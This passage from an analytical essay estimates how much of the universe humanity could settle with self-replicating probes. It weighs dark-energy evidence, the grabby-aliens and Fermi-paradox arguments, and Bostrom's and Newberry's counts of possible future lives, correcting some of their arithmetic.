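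The assumption of full automation seems much more doubtful to me than the efficiency figures. The machines would have to make all their own parts from Mercury's rock, including electronics and spare parts for the factories. NASA had a design for a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980, but nobody has built one. If a thousandth of the parts had to come from Earth, Earth's industry would limit the growth.

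### A probe that copies itself

Sending a fleet big enough to settle a galaxy would take far too many resources. Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending a self-replicating probe instead. Its payload, the replicator, would land on an asteroid or planet and build whatever the settlement needs. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, from a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 using very conservative assumptions. The best argument for a far smaller replicator is the acorn, which can weigh one gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making acorns.

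Information adds very little weight. A diamond that stored bits as two different kinds of carbon atom could hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes as a reasonable estimate for the connections in a human brain, so one gram of this diamond could store the connections of about 60 million brains.

Launching the probes is the easier part, because a fixed machine such as a magnetic accelerator or a laser can provide the push and stay behind. To stop, each probe has to carry a rocket and its fuel. A rocket that slows down by Δv needs a starting mass m₀ for a final mass m₁, where

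Δv = c × tanh[(I/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

The effective speed of a rocket's exhaust is I, and c is the speed of light. If a share η of the fuel's mass turns into energy, I/c is √(2η − η²). Armstrong and Sandberg put I/c at about 0.04 for a fission rocket, so stopping a replicator from half the speed of light takes a starting mass about a million times the replicator's own, most of it fuel. Fusion and antimatter rockets have faster exhaust, so they need less fuel to stop from the same speed and allow faster launches.

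Probes also hit dust. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram strikes with the energy of a grenade, which is the most that Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe can survive. The number of probes to launch for each one that arrives is

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the longest journeys they get about 31 and round it up to 40. Slower probes can survive larger grains and don't go as far, so two per galaxy are enough.

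They assume that the swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output and that half of that ends up in the probes. The time it would take to power the whole launch is then:

| Rocket for stopping | Launch speed | Probe mass | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission | 50% of c | 35 t | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% of c | 15 t | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
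| Antimatter | 99% of c | 5 kg | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% of c | 1 kg | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probe masses are for the 30-gram replicator. A probe with no rocket relies on the expansion of space to slow it down, which takes a very long time and suits only trips to the most distant galaxies.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a society spread over a few stars could power the launch with spare energy, without halting all its other activity for six hours. Each replicator would then build a swarm of its own and send probes to the stars of its new galaxy, so two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star.

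### Why the counts of galaxies differ

Armstrong and Sandberg find that their fastest probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies, while Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion. Part of the difference is that Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies. Ord uses a later estimate of galaxies per unit of volume that includes fainter ones and is a little over twice theirs.

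The rest comes from speed. Ord's figure is for something that travels at the speed of light. He also shows that a craft that maintains a constant fraction of that speed covers the same fraction of the distance, so the number of galaxies it can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed. But Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, so they lose momentum as space expands. By the time the universe has doubled in size since launch, a probe launched at 50% of the speed of light has slowed to 28% relative to the galaxies it passes, while one launched at 99% has slowed only to 96%.

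| Launch speed | Furthest distance, coasting | Bright galaxies reached | Furthest distance, constant speed | All galaxies reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of c | 4.0 billion light-years | 1.16 × 10⁸ | 8.3 billion light-years | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| 80% of c | 7.6 billion light-years | 7.62 × 10⁸ | 13.2 billion light-years | 9.0 × 10⁹ |
| 99% of c | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 × 10⁹ | 16.3 billion light-years | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |

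The coasting figures come from Armstrong and Sandberg, and the others come from applying Ord's rule to his unrounded count of 17.5 billion. At half the speed of light, the two methods' results differ by a factor of nearly 20, mostly because of coasting.

A craft could keep up its speed by stopping at galaxies along the way to refuel and accelerate again. Galaxies are typically millions of light-years apart, so Ord expects the stops to take up little of the journey and the average speed to be close to the top speed. Armstrong and Sandberg preferred direct flights because a zigzag route takes longer. For slow craft, though, refuelling seems well worth the detour.

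A civilisation with only very slow spacecraft might have to stay in the Milky Way. Ord puts the speed needed to escape the galaxy from here at about 0.2% of the speed of light.

### Which assumptions matter most

The replicator's mass is the least certain number in the design, since Armstrong and Sandberg's lower and upper bounds for the mass of a useful one differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude. A 500-tonne replicator increases the launch time from hours to centuries or millennia, which is still very short compared with the journey. However, those times account only for the energy required. A fission probe carrying 500 tonnes would weigh about 500 million tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fissile fuel, and the full set of probes would need roughly 40,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains. They suggest aiming at clusters of galaxies and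 spreading out from there, which could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but the probes would still need too much uranium. A probe carrying a heavy replicator would probably have to use fusion or fly more slowly.

Fission efficiency matters because it appears in the exponent of the equation for a probe's mass. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a rocket could extract 90% of the energy available from its uranium, perhaps by reprocessing the spent fuel on board, and they admit this may be the least conservative part of their design. They say present reactor designs could reach more than 50%. Using 50% in their equation raises the mass of a probe from 31 tonnes to about 3,400 tonnes and the launch time from half an hour to two days. At 5%, each probe would need nearly three times the mass of Mercury.

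Such a poor engine would mainly reduce how far a civilisation could go, because it could still travel more slowly. Even at 5% efficiency, a probe would need a mass of only about 1.4 tonnes to stop from a tenth of the speed of light. If the civilisation kept up that speed by refuelling, it could reach a thousandth of the affectable universe, or about 20 million galaxies.

The energy budget for antimatter assumes that half of the energy used to make the fuel ends up in it, which is wildly optimistic by present standards. But even if only a billionth did, the swarm could make all the fuel in under 20,000 years.

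Dust is more worrying. It is so much denser inside our galaxy that Armstrong and Sandberg think a direct launch from the Sun may be unfeasible, and they suggest staging points roughly ten thousand light-years outside the Milky Way. They also warn that ten times as many large grains between galaxies would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group at all. By their own formula, though, 40 probes per target would still be enough to cross about 1.4 billion light-years. The number needed for the very furthest galaxies would rise from 31 to about 7 × 10¹⁴, which is impractical, but a civilisation could go in several stages.

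The formula also assumes that every probe can fold into a cross-section of one square centimetre. This is plausible for a one-kilogram probe, but a 35-tonne probe that thin would be about 18 kilometres long even if it were as dense as uranium. A rod ten centimetres across would be only about 230 metres long, but on the same dust model around 50 probes would have to be sent to each galaxy instead of two. The launch would take about half a day.

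This arithmetic doesn't show whether a machine could work after billions of years in space. Spare probes help against random accidents. If only one in a thousand still worked on arrival, the six-hour launch would take about four months. Spares don't help against a flaw that all the probes share, such as a material that slowly turns brittle under radiation, and nobody can test a design for a billion years before sending it. Shorter flights again seem safer. Ord notes that craft moving between groups of galaxies would have to last for millions of years, and lists damage resistance, self-repair and redundancy as ways to do it. But going in short stages also means many more generations of copying, and so more chances for mistakes or changes of purpose.

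### The case for doubt

Existing spacecraft fall far short of this. NASA's Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second, or less than 0.006% of the speed of light. It would have to be about 35 times faster to escape the galaxy. Breakthrough Starshot, a private project announced in 2016, proposed using lasers on the ground to push probes weighing a few grams to about 20% of the speed of light. The probes would fly past a nearby star, but none has flown. Even if the plan worked, it would support only the launch part of Armstrong and Sandberg's design, leaving stopping, landing and self-replication untested.

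Many sceptics of interstellar settlement have crewed ships in mind. In Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* (2015), a starship's closed ecosystem slowly breaks down over a voyage of several generations, and the destination proves deadly. These are good reasons to doubt that flesh-and-blood humans will make the trip, which Ord agrees would be particularly difficult for them. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a machine could go first and build a habitat, or run digital minds, when it arrived.

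Armstrong and Sandberg also consider whether technology might have a ceiling well below what they assume. A limit on automation, on the speed of large objects or on the lifetime of machines could rule out the whole scheme. They see no theoretical reason to expect such a limit. That is some evidence against one, but physics allows many things that may never be practical, and the scheme relies on a series of untested machines, any of which could fail. They reply that most steps have alternatives, such as a shield where spare probes aren't enough, or a magnetic sail in place of a rocket. I find this fairly persuasive for the launch and the flight, but less so for the replicator, which every version of the plan needs. Their result also makes it more puzzling that no other civilisation seems to have carried out such a plan.

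If ships could travel between stars but not between galaxies, the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars would still be available. That is several billion times fewer than Ord's lowest count of stars. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that even fairly slow ships could settle the galaxy's disc in 50 million to one billion years.

### If dark energy is not constant

The 16.5 billion light-years depend on dark energy keeping the same density forever. Cosmologists describe its behaviour with a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 if the density is constant. Ord distinguishes three other possibilities:

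- If w lies between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies are reachable.
- If w is above −1/3, acceleration stops and there is no limit on how many galaxies a traveller could eventually reach.
- If w stays below −1, expansion becomes so violent that it tears apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, in what cosmologists call the Big Rip. A civilisation would have much less time.

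A simplified universe that contains only dark energy shows how much w matters. For a constant w, the furthest reachable distance is

D = (c/H₀) / [1 − 3(1 + w)/2]

where H₀ is the present rate of expansion. Raising w from −1 to −0.9 increases the distance by 18% and the volume by about 60%. As w approaches −1/3 the distance goes to infinity. Small departures from −1 therefore make little difference to an argument about powers of ten, but a large one would matter enormously.

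The best evidence for a departure comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that measures the distances of millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred spacing between galaxies, now about 500 million light-years. Astronomers can use it as a ruler to see how fast space was expanding at different times. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. On their own, these data fit a constant dark energy well. When the DESI team combined them with the cosmic microwave background and with exploding stars called type Ia supernovae, a changing dark energy fitted better, by 2.8 to 4.2σ depending on the set of supernovae. (σ, or sigma, measures how unlikely a result would be as a statistical fluke, and physicists usually ask for 5σ before they claim a discovery.)

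The evidence has weakened since then. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (García-García, Ferreira and Wolf, 2026) reports that recalibrating the supernovae behind the 4.2σ result lowered it to 3.2σ. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues, 2026) added information about how galaxies cluster in threes and found 3.1σ from the full combination, while DESI's data alone stayed within 1σ of constant dark energy. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which adds measurements from the South Pole Telescope, reports that two of the three supernova sets now give less than 3σ.

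The preference might even disappear if the early universe scattered more of the microwave background's light than cosmologists usually assume. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) finds no evidence for it in the microwave background and DESI data under that assumption. Experts disagree about how to interpret the DESI result. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by it, while the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. The analysis of DESI's full five-year map is due in 2027, according to Centrum.cz.

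Cosmologists usually describe changing dark energy with w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where w₀ is the value today and wₐ measures how it has changed. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines the Dark Energy Survey's six years of data with DESI's and gets w₀ = −0.84 and wₐ = −0.53, a deviation of 2.3σ from a constant. If the change is real and w kept following this formula, it would pass −1/3 when the universe had almost doubled in size. The expansion would then stop accelerating, which would remove the limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach.

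Relying on this would be a mistake, because the formula is a convenient fit to the past and w may not keep following it. Better measurements may not help much. García-García and colleagues examine theories in which a field that fills space drives the expansion. In these theories, the field has changed so little over cosmic history that very different versions predict almost the same observations, and they expect this problem to persist even with the next generation of surveys. Those versions can still give different predictions for the next hundred billion years, when most of the settling would happen.

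Even if acceleration does end, being able to travel any distance may not give a civilisation unlimited resources. Ord points out that most matter may decay before travellers reach the more distant places, and that other civilisations would eventually block their path. However, Dyson's scheme for endless life on finite energy might become possible again in a region of space that kept growing while its parts stayed in contact. If dark energy fades, gravity could also pull everything back together in a Big Crunch, which Schilling describes as a remote possibility. Distant galaxies would then move towards us, but the microwave background would heat up again, and a civilisation that had saved its energy for a colder universe would have waited too long to use it.

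## Would other civilisations take the resources anyway?

Other civilisations could make the loss smaller in two ways. If they expand too, they limit how much of the universe humanity could hold, so there is less to lose. And if humanity dies out or stays at home, they may settle the same galaxies and create something valuable. Both effects are very uncertain, because nobody has found any aliens, and estimates run from thousands of expanding civilisations in the observable universe to none.

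### What extinction costs if others move in

Suppose that humanity would end up holding H units of resources, after allowing for rivals. If it never expanded, others would eventually take a share s of those units and get r times as much value from each as humanity would have. Then

loss = H × (1 − s × r)

With H = 100 and s = 90%, the loss depends heavily on r:

| Worth of others' use | Value they create | Loss from human extinction |
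| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Half as much as ours | 45 | 55 |
| Just as much as ours | 90 | 10 |

If aliens filled their galaxies with suffering, r would be negative and the loss would exceed 100. If r were above about 1.11, the aliens would create more value than humanity would have. This calculation leaves out the harm to people alive at the time of the extinction.

Replacement makes the loss small only if s and r are both very close to 1. Even in the last row, the loss falls by only one power of ten. Cutting it a thousandfold would require s × r to be 0.999.

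On this reckoning, permanent stagnation loses about as much value as extinction, because both leave the galaxies to other civilisations. Flawed realisation is different because humanity would take the resources and keep aliens out. If humanity took all 100 units and got only one unit of value from them, it would lose the other 99, however much value the aliens would have got from them.

### Spheres that stop where they meet

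The physicist S. Jay Olson, in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), modelled how expanding civilisations would divide up the universe. He assumed that they appear at random places and send self-replicating probes in every direction. Each controls a sphere that stops growing only where it meets another. Civilisations that never expand take up so little room that they can be left out of the model, so even a tiny minority of expanders would determine how the galaxies are divided.

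A place is still empty today if no civilisation arose early enough and near enough to have reached it. If m is the expected number that would have, the chance of none is e⁻ᵐ. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, gives

m ≈ 1268 × α × v³

where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light and α is the peak rate at which expanding civilisations appear, per cubic billion light-years per billion years. At half the speed of light, m reaches 1 when α is only 0.006. That is one new civilisation every billion years in a cube more than 5 billion light-years across, yet about 63% of space would already have an owner.

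Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, worked out what a single neighbour would cost. Whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. Suppose that humanity sets out just as it sees a civilisation begin to expand 3 billion light-years away. The neighbour has been growing for all the time its light took to get here, so the boundary between the two bends around humanity's side. His formulas give these results:

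| Expansion speed of both | Share of its unrivalled territory humanity keeps | Share of that the neighbour would take if humanity stayed home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% of c | 55% | 55% |
| 60% of c | 27% | 85% |
| 90% of c | 6% | 97% |
| 99% of c | 0.6% | over 99% |

The last column gives s from the earlier formula. A rival fast enough to take most of humanity's territory would also replace humanity in almost all of the remaining territory. Faster travel increases the latecomer's territory only up to about 75% of the speed of light. Above that speed, the latecomer loses more to the neighbour's head start than it gains from the extra reach. Two such neighbours 90 degrees apart in the sky would limit humanity's expansion in every direction at speeds above about 76% of the speed of light.

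### Grabby aliens

Astronomers have seen no expanding civilisations, but Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argued in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that such civilisations probably already control much of the universe. In their model, these "grabby" civilisations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them.

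The argument starts from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. In this model, intelligent life requires n "hard steps", perhaps including the origin of life, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. If their planets are habitable, nearly all civilisations should arise long after ours.

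Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by a deadline. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who finds themselves in an empty region must have arisen before that happened. They fit the model's three parameters as follows:

- The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history. When all n steps succeed within a window T, each takes T/(n + 1) on average, and so does the time left over at the end. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion left, which implies 3.9 steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.
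- The timescale comes from today's date, which they treat as a random draw from the dates when grabby civilisations begin.
- The speed comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would be visible for a long time before they arrived, and would look enormous. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers get to see them coming. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit badly.

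On these estimates, grabby civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, neighbours are roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart. Our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. If humanity stayed at home, the nearest frontier would take about twice as long to get here, because it would have to cover the whole distance. The neighbours eventually fill everything, so s is close to 100% and the size of the loss depends almost entirely on r.

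Every part of this fit is open to question. If evolution spent much of Earth's history waiting for something slow but inevitable, such as a build-up of oxygen, fewer hard steps would fit the same dates. If planets around small, long-lived stars can't support complex life, humanity isn't especially early, and there is much less need for a deadline to explain its timing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also argues that expanding machines could leave only faint traces, so an apparently empty sky is weaker evidence than the grabby model assumes. Hanson and colleagues had accepted that if the changes are subtle, we can't infer the speed of expansion from the sky. Rival civilisations could then be expanding more slowly and be much closer.

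### The case that we are alone

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the other civilisations were. There are so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life at each one should have produced civilisations we could see. The conflict between that expectation and the lack of any sign of them became known as the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the paradox arises from a mistake in handling uncertainty.

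"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

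"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" then applies the same method to the Drake equation, the usual formula for the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. It estimates a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilisations. Including that evidence raises the estimates to 53–99.6% and 39–85%. Failed searches for radio signals raise them only slightly, while the absence of any settlement here raises them most.

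The result depends mainly on the judgement that the rate at which life begins is uncertain by dozens of powers of ten. That seems reasonable to me, since nobody has observed life beginning. Even with every other factor set to the most hopeful estimate in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is 32%.

If we are alone in the observable universe, there is almost no scope for another civilisation to replace us. A civilisation setting out now could travel at most 16.5 billion light-years, so a rival would have to start within 33 billion light-years of us to reach anything we could reach. The observable universe extends further than that, so only civilisations that have yet to arise could take our place.

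### What our own existence tells us

Whether to expect neighbouring civilisations depends partly on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which is unresolved. The self-sampling assumption treats us as a random draw from the observers of our kind who actually exist, so it favours theories that make us typical. The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers like us exist, so it makes a crowded universe more likely. The emptiness of our region is evidence against that, because a universe full of expanding civilisations would have left no room for us.

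In 2020, Olson applied the self-indication assumption, starting with the rate α equally likely to have any order of magnitude. The result hardly depends on anything else. At any reasonable expansion speed, m averages 1, which implies that expanders already hold half the universe on average. The chance that light from at least one of them has reached us is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That is 88% at half the speed of light and 27% at nine-tenths.

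Olson and Ord (2021) showed in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* that the same reasoning also favours a low chance that a civilisation like ours ever expands, because many such civilisations could then exist without filling the universe. Someone who started out thinking this chance was equally likely to be 1% or 50% should end up thinking 1% is fifty times as likely as 50%.

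The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compared the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions using the same starting estimates. Under self-indication, it is almost certain that many grabby civilisations lie in the region we could affect in future. Under self-sampling, there is about an 85% chance that there are none, which contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly used the same assumption. But the self-sampling result reverses if planets around long-lived stars can definitely support advanced life.

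In an expected-value calculation, the possibility that we are alone counts for more than its probability suggests, because humanity would have much more to lose. If humanity had no rivals and expanded at half the speed of light, it could reach nearly 5 billion galaxies, assuming Hanson and colleagues' galaxy density. That is 160 to 50,000 times as many as they expect it to hold if it has neighbours. If the factor is 1,000, a 1% chance of being alone adds about ten times as much to the expected loss as a 99% chance of having neighbours, even if the neighbours would create nothing of value.

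One reply is that a crowded universe contains many civilisations in our position. If they reason as we do, then under some decision theories, our choice also settles theirs, which multiplies what is at stake. The Center on Long-Term Risk looked for the scenario that someone who reasons this way and cares about total welfare should bet on. In that scenario, a volume the size of the observable universe contains about 150 grabby civilisations, and one from Earth would get 31% of everything it could affect. Rivals would take only about half of what humanity could otherwise have reached at the assumed expansion speed.

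### Would aliens use the resources well?

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* separates the claim that other civilisations will take most resources whether or not humanity expands from the claim that they would do about as much good with those resources as humanity would. If both are true, preventing extinction matters less, and making sure that any civilisation from Earth has good aims matters more.

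The usual argument for equal value is that if we judged an expanding civilisation without knowing whether it was ours, we would have no reason to rate it above or below average. The strength of this argument depends on what is valuable. If it is happiness, any creatures that can feel it might produce it. The argument is weaker if what matters is love, humour and music in roughly their human forms, because aliens may produce hardly any of these. People who think that value depends on the attitudes of whoever is judging also have a reason to put r below 1, since our descendants are more likely than aliens to share our attitudes.

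A more pessimistic argument is that selection favours the civilisations that spread fastest, so they will hold the most galaxies, whatever they want them for. Olson adds that a badly designed superintelligence could start expanding by accident, in which case its makers' values would not matter. Both dangers also apply to humanity, so they lower the value of any expansion and give little reason to think that aliens would do worse than us. Similarly, the hopeful argument that only cooperative civilisations survive long enough to expand gives little reason to think that aliens would do better, because humanity would also have to be cooperative to survive that long.

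People alive now can try to improve what humanity does with its future, but they cannot influence the values of a civilisation a billion light-years away. An average r somewhat below 1 therefore seems most defensible to me, with a very wide spread around it. If r were 0.8, a fifth of the loss would remain even if others took all the resources.

### A second chance on Earth

A replacement might also evolve on Earth. Bostrom uses "humanity" broadly enough that a new species could inherit the potential ours had lost. He thought this very far from certain, because many disasters that killed every human would also kill the great apes, and a new intelligent species might lack the qualities we have reason to value.

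The hard-steps model suggests that the chance of a successor civilisation depends heavily on what survives the disaster. If evolution had to repeat only easy steps, the remaining billion or so years would probably be enough. But if the disaster had undone one hard step with an average waiting time of 50 billion years, the chance of repeating it in 1.1 billion years would be about 2%. For two such steps, the chance would be about 0.02%. The delay itself would matter much less, because even after a billion years a successor could still reach more than 80% of today's affectable universe.

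## How many lives are at stake, and how does delay compare with permanent loss?

Published estimates of how many people could live in the future range from 10¹⁶, if humanity never leaves Earth, to 10⁵⁸, if digital minds use the light of every star within reach. Most of that gap comes from the number of stars a civilisation reaches and the share of each star's light it captures. Each year of delay in settling space would lose an enormous number of these lives, but only about one five-billionth of the total. For anyone who simply adds up lives, reaching technological maturity at all therefore matters far more than reaching it soon.

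### From one planet to many

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom started with people who stay on Earth. He supposed that a billion of them could live here sustainably for another billion years. If each life lasts a century, the total is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

The assumption of a billion people is cautious, since that is about an eighth of today's population. The assumption of a billion years is less cautious, because it is based on how long Earth might stay habitable rather than how long humanity is likely to last.

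For biological people on other planets, Bostrom gives 10³⁴ years of life and lists the inputs in a note. Probes can reach a distance of 4.74 billion parsecs, or about 15.5 billion light-years. Ordinary matter in that region has an average density of 4.55 × 10⁻²⁸ kilograms per cubic metre, which comes to 6 × 10⁵¹ kilograms, or 3 × 10²¹ times the mass of the Sun. The note then gives a "luminosity ratio of stars" of about 100. The figures work out if this means that a hundredth of the matter is in stars, which leaves about 3 × 10¹⁹ stars like the Sun. One star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years:

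3 × 10¹⁹ stars × 1/1,000 × 10⁹ people × 10⁹ years = 3 × 10³⁴ years of life

Bostrom admits that the share of matter in stars, the share of stars with a suitable planet and the population of each planet are debatable, but argues that changing them by a few powers of ten would hardly affect the conclusion. His count of stars is low, since Ord's lowest count for the affectable universe is about 30 times higher.

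### From planets to starlight

Bostrom's estimate for digital minds is 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life. It uses the same stars, with the 10²⁵ minds per star that Bradbury's computers could run, for the five billion years that an average star shines:

3 × 10¹⁹ stars × 10²⁵ minds × 5 × 10⁹ years = 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ years of life

As with the estimates for a single star, most of this increase comes from using more starlight, not from the switch to digital people. In the biological estimate, only one star in every thousand is used, and everyone around that star lives on a single planet.

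The table converts the estimates into 100-year lives and shows how much each cause contributes. The intermediate rows, which are not Bostrom's, use today's average power consumption of 2,500 watts per person to show what capturing the starlight adds before anyone becomes digital.

| What changes | Factor | Total lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | | 10¹⁶ |
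| 3 × 10¹⁶ habitable planets instead of one | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10³² |
| Every star in use instead of one in a thousand | 1,000 | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| All of each star's light, at 2,500 watts per person | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Five billion years instead of one billion | 5 | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Digital minds at 38 watts each | 65 | 1.5 × 10⁵² |
| Computers close to the Landauer limit | 10⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁵⁷ |
| More stars, longer-lived stars and costlier minds | 7 | 10⁵⁸ |

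A shortage of matter could make the advantage of digital minds larger than the factor of 65 in the table. The Sun's four rocky planets weigh about 1.2 × 10²⁵ kilograms, which is only 80 kilograms for each of the 1.5 × 10²³ people the Sun's light could support. If each person needed 1,000 tonnes of habitat, those planets would provide enough material for about 10¹⁹ people. With similar planets around every star, the biological total would be about 2 × 10⁴⁶ lives. The digital estimate would then be nearly a million times higher, but the biological total would still be enormous if computers could not be conscious.

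The last two rows lead to the estimate in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage also online as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the total as at least 10⁸⁵ operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives at 10²⁷ operations each. An encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, edited by Pablo and Leo, gives Bostrom's range for the number of reachable stars as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. If there are 10²⁰ stars and each shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, each would have to power 10⁴⁷ operations a second.

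The passage calls its assumptions about the efficiency of computers "quite conservative", which is questionable. At 10⁴⁷ operations a second, the Sun's output provides 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each operation, barely more than the minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. If a useful operation erased a thousand bits, a room-temperature computer would fall short of that rate by a factor of several hundred. Bostrom points out that reversible or colder computers could do better than his estimate, so the total may still be attainable. But the 2013 figure is a safer lower bound because it leaves a wide margin above that minimum.

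*Superintelligence* also gives a higher estimate for biological people. It assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is or could become habitable, which gives about 10³⁵ lives. The 2013 figure of 10³⁴ is in years of life rather than whole lives, so the later estimate is several hundred times larger. Because of the same difference in units, the later digital estimate is about a million times larger than the earlier one, rather than ten thousand times.

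All these totals assume that no other civilisation has taken the stars. When a reader of the online passage raised the possibility of grabby aliens, the reply was to "divide by 1000 or something". That factor is within the range of 160 to 50,000 given in the last section and would reduce 10⁵⁸ lives to 10⁵⁵.

### Small reductions in risk

Bostrom used the totals to show how much a tiny reduction in existential risk could be worth. On the Earth-only estimate, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million (10⁸) lives in expectation.

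For the digital estimate, he allowed only a 1% chance that 10⁵² lives was right, and lowered the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The result should be

10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

The paper instead gives the value as a hundred billion times that of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. That is too small by a factor of ten billion, so the claim would be true even if the estimate had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right. This error doesn't affect the number of lives at stake, and neither does the paper's figure of 10⁷¹ operations, which is also too low.

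### How many lives should we expect?

Bostrom's figures are for how many people could live if things went well. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, tried to estimate the expected number, which requires giving each scenario a probability. Newberry found no serious earlier attempt to do this.

Newberry estimates about 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on Earth, assuming a population of 11 billion and another million years of survival. This is about a hundredth of Bostrom's figure because Newberry assumes about eleven times as many people but a thousandth of the time. Newberry bases the million years on natural extinction risks, which are probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, judging by the age of our species. Mammal species typically last between one and ten million years.

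Humanity may destroy itself much sooner. Newberry argues that this risk affects humanity's expected lifespan less than one might think, because early extinction can remove at most a million years, while learning to control the dangers could add hundreds of millions. For example, a 99% chance of extinction tomorrow and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years give an expected lifespan of ten million years.

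Newberry also estimated the number of lives if humanity expands into space:

| Region settled | Biological lives | Digital lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Affectable universe | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

The Sun emits about two billion times as much light as reaches Earth, so Newberry multiplies Earth's population by two billion to get about 2 × 10¹⁹ people. A civilisation throughout the Solar System might last from a million years to the five billion years the Sun has left. Newberry treats every length in that range as equally likely, which gives an average of 2.5 billion years. The choice of distribution makes little difference, since treating every power of ten as equally likely would still give an average of about 590 million years.

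Newberry assumes that 1% of each star's light powers digital minds that each use 20 watts, the same as a human brain. This gives a total of 10⁵⁴ lives. That is about a hundred times Bostrom's 2013 estimate, mainly because Newberry allows a civilisation to last for trillions of years and counts many more stars.

These numbers also contain mistakes. Multiplying 2 × 10¹⁹ people per star by the 10¹¹ stars of the Milky Way gives about 10³⁰ people, but Newberry prints 10²⁵. The biological totals for the Milky Way and the affectable universe should therefore be about 100,000 times higher. Newberry errs in the opposite direction in an example for an extremely sceptical reader, who gives the Solar System a 1-in-10,000 chance and anything larger no chance. Newberry reports 10²⁸ expected lives, but the stated inputs give about 10²³, which is still a trillion times the number of people who have ever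 lived.

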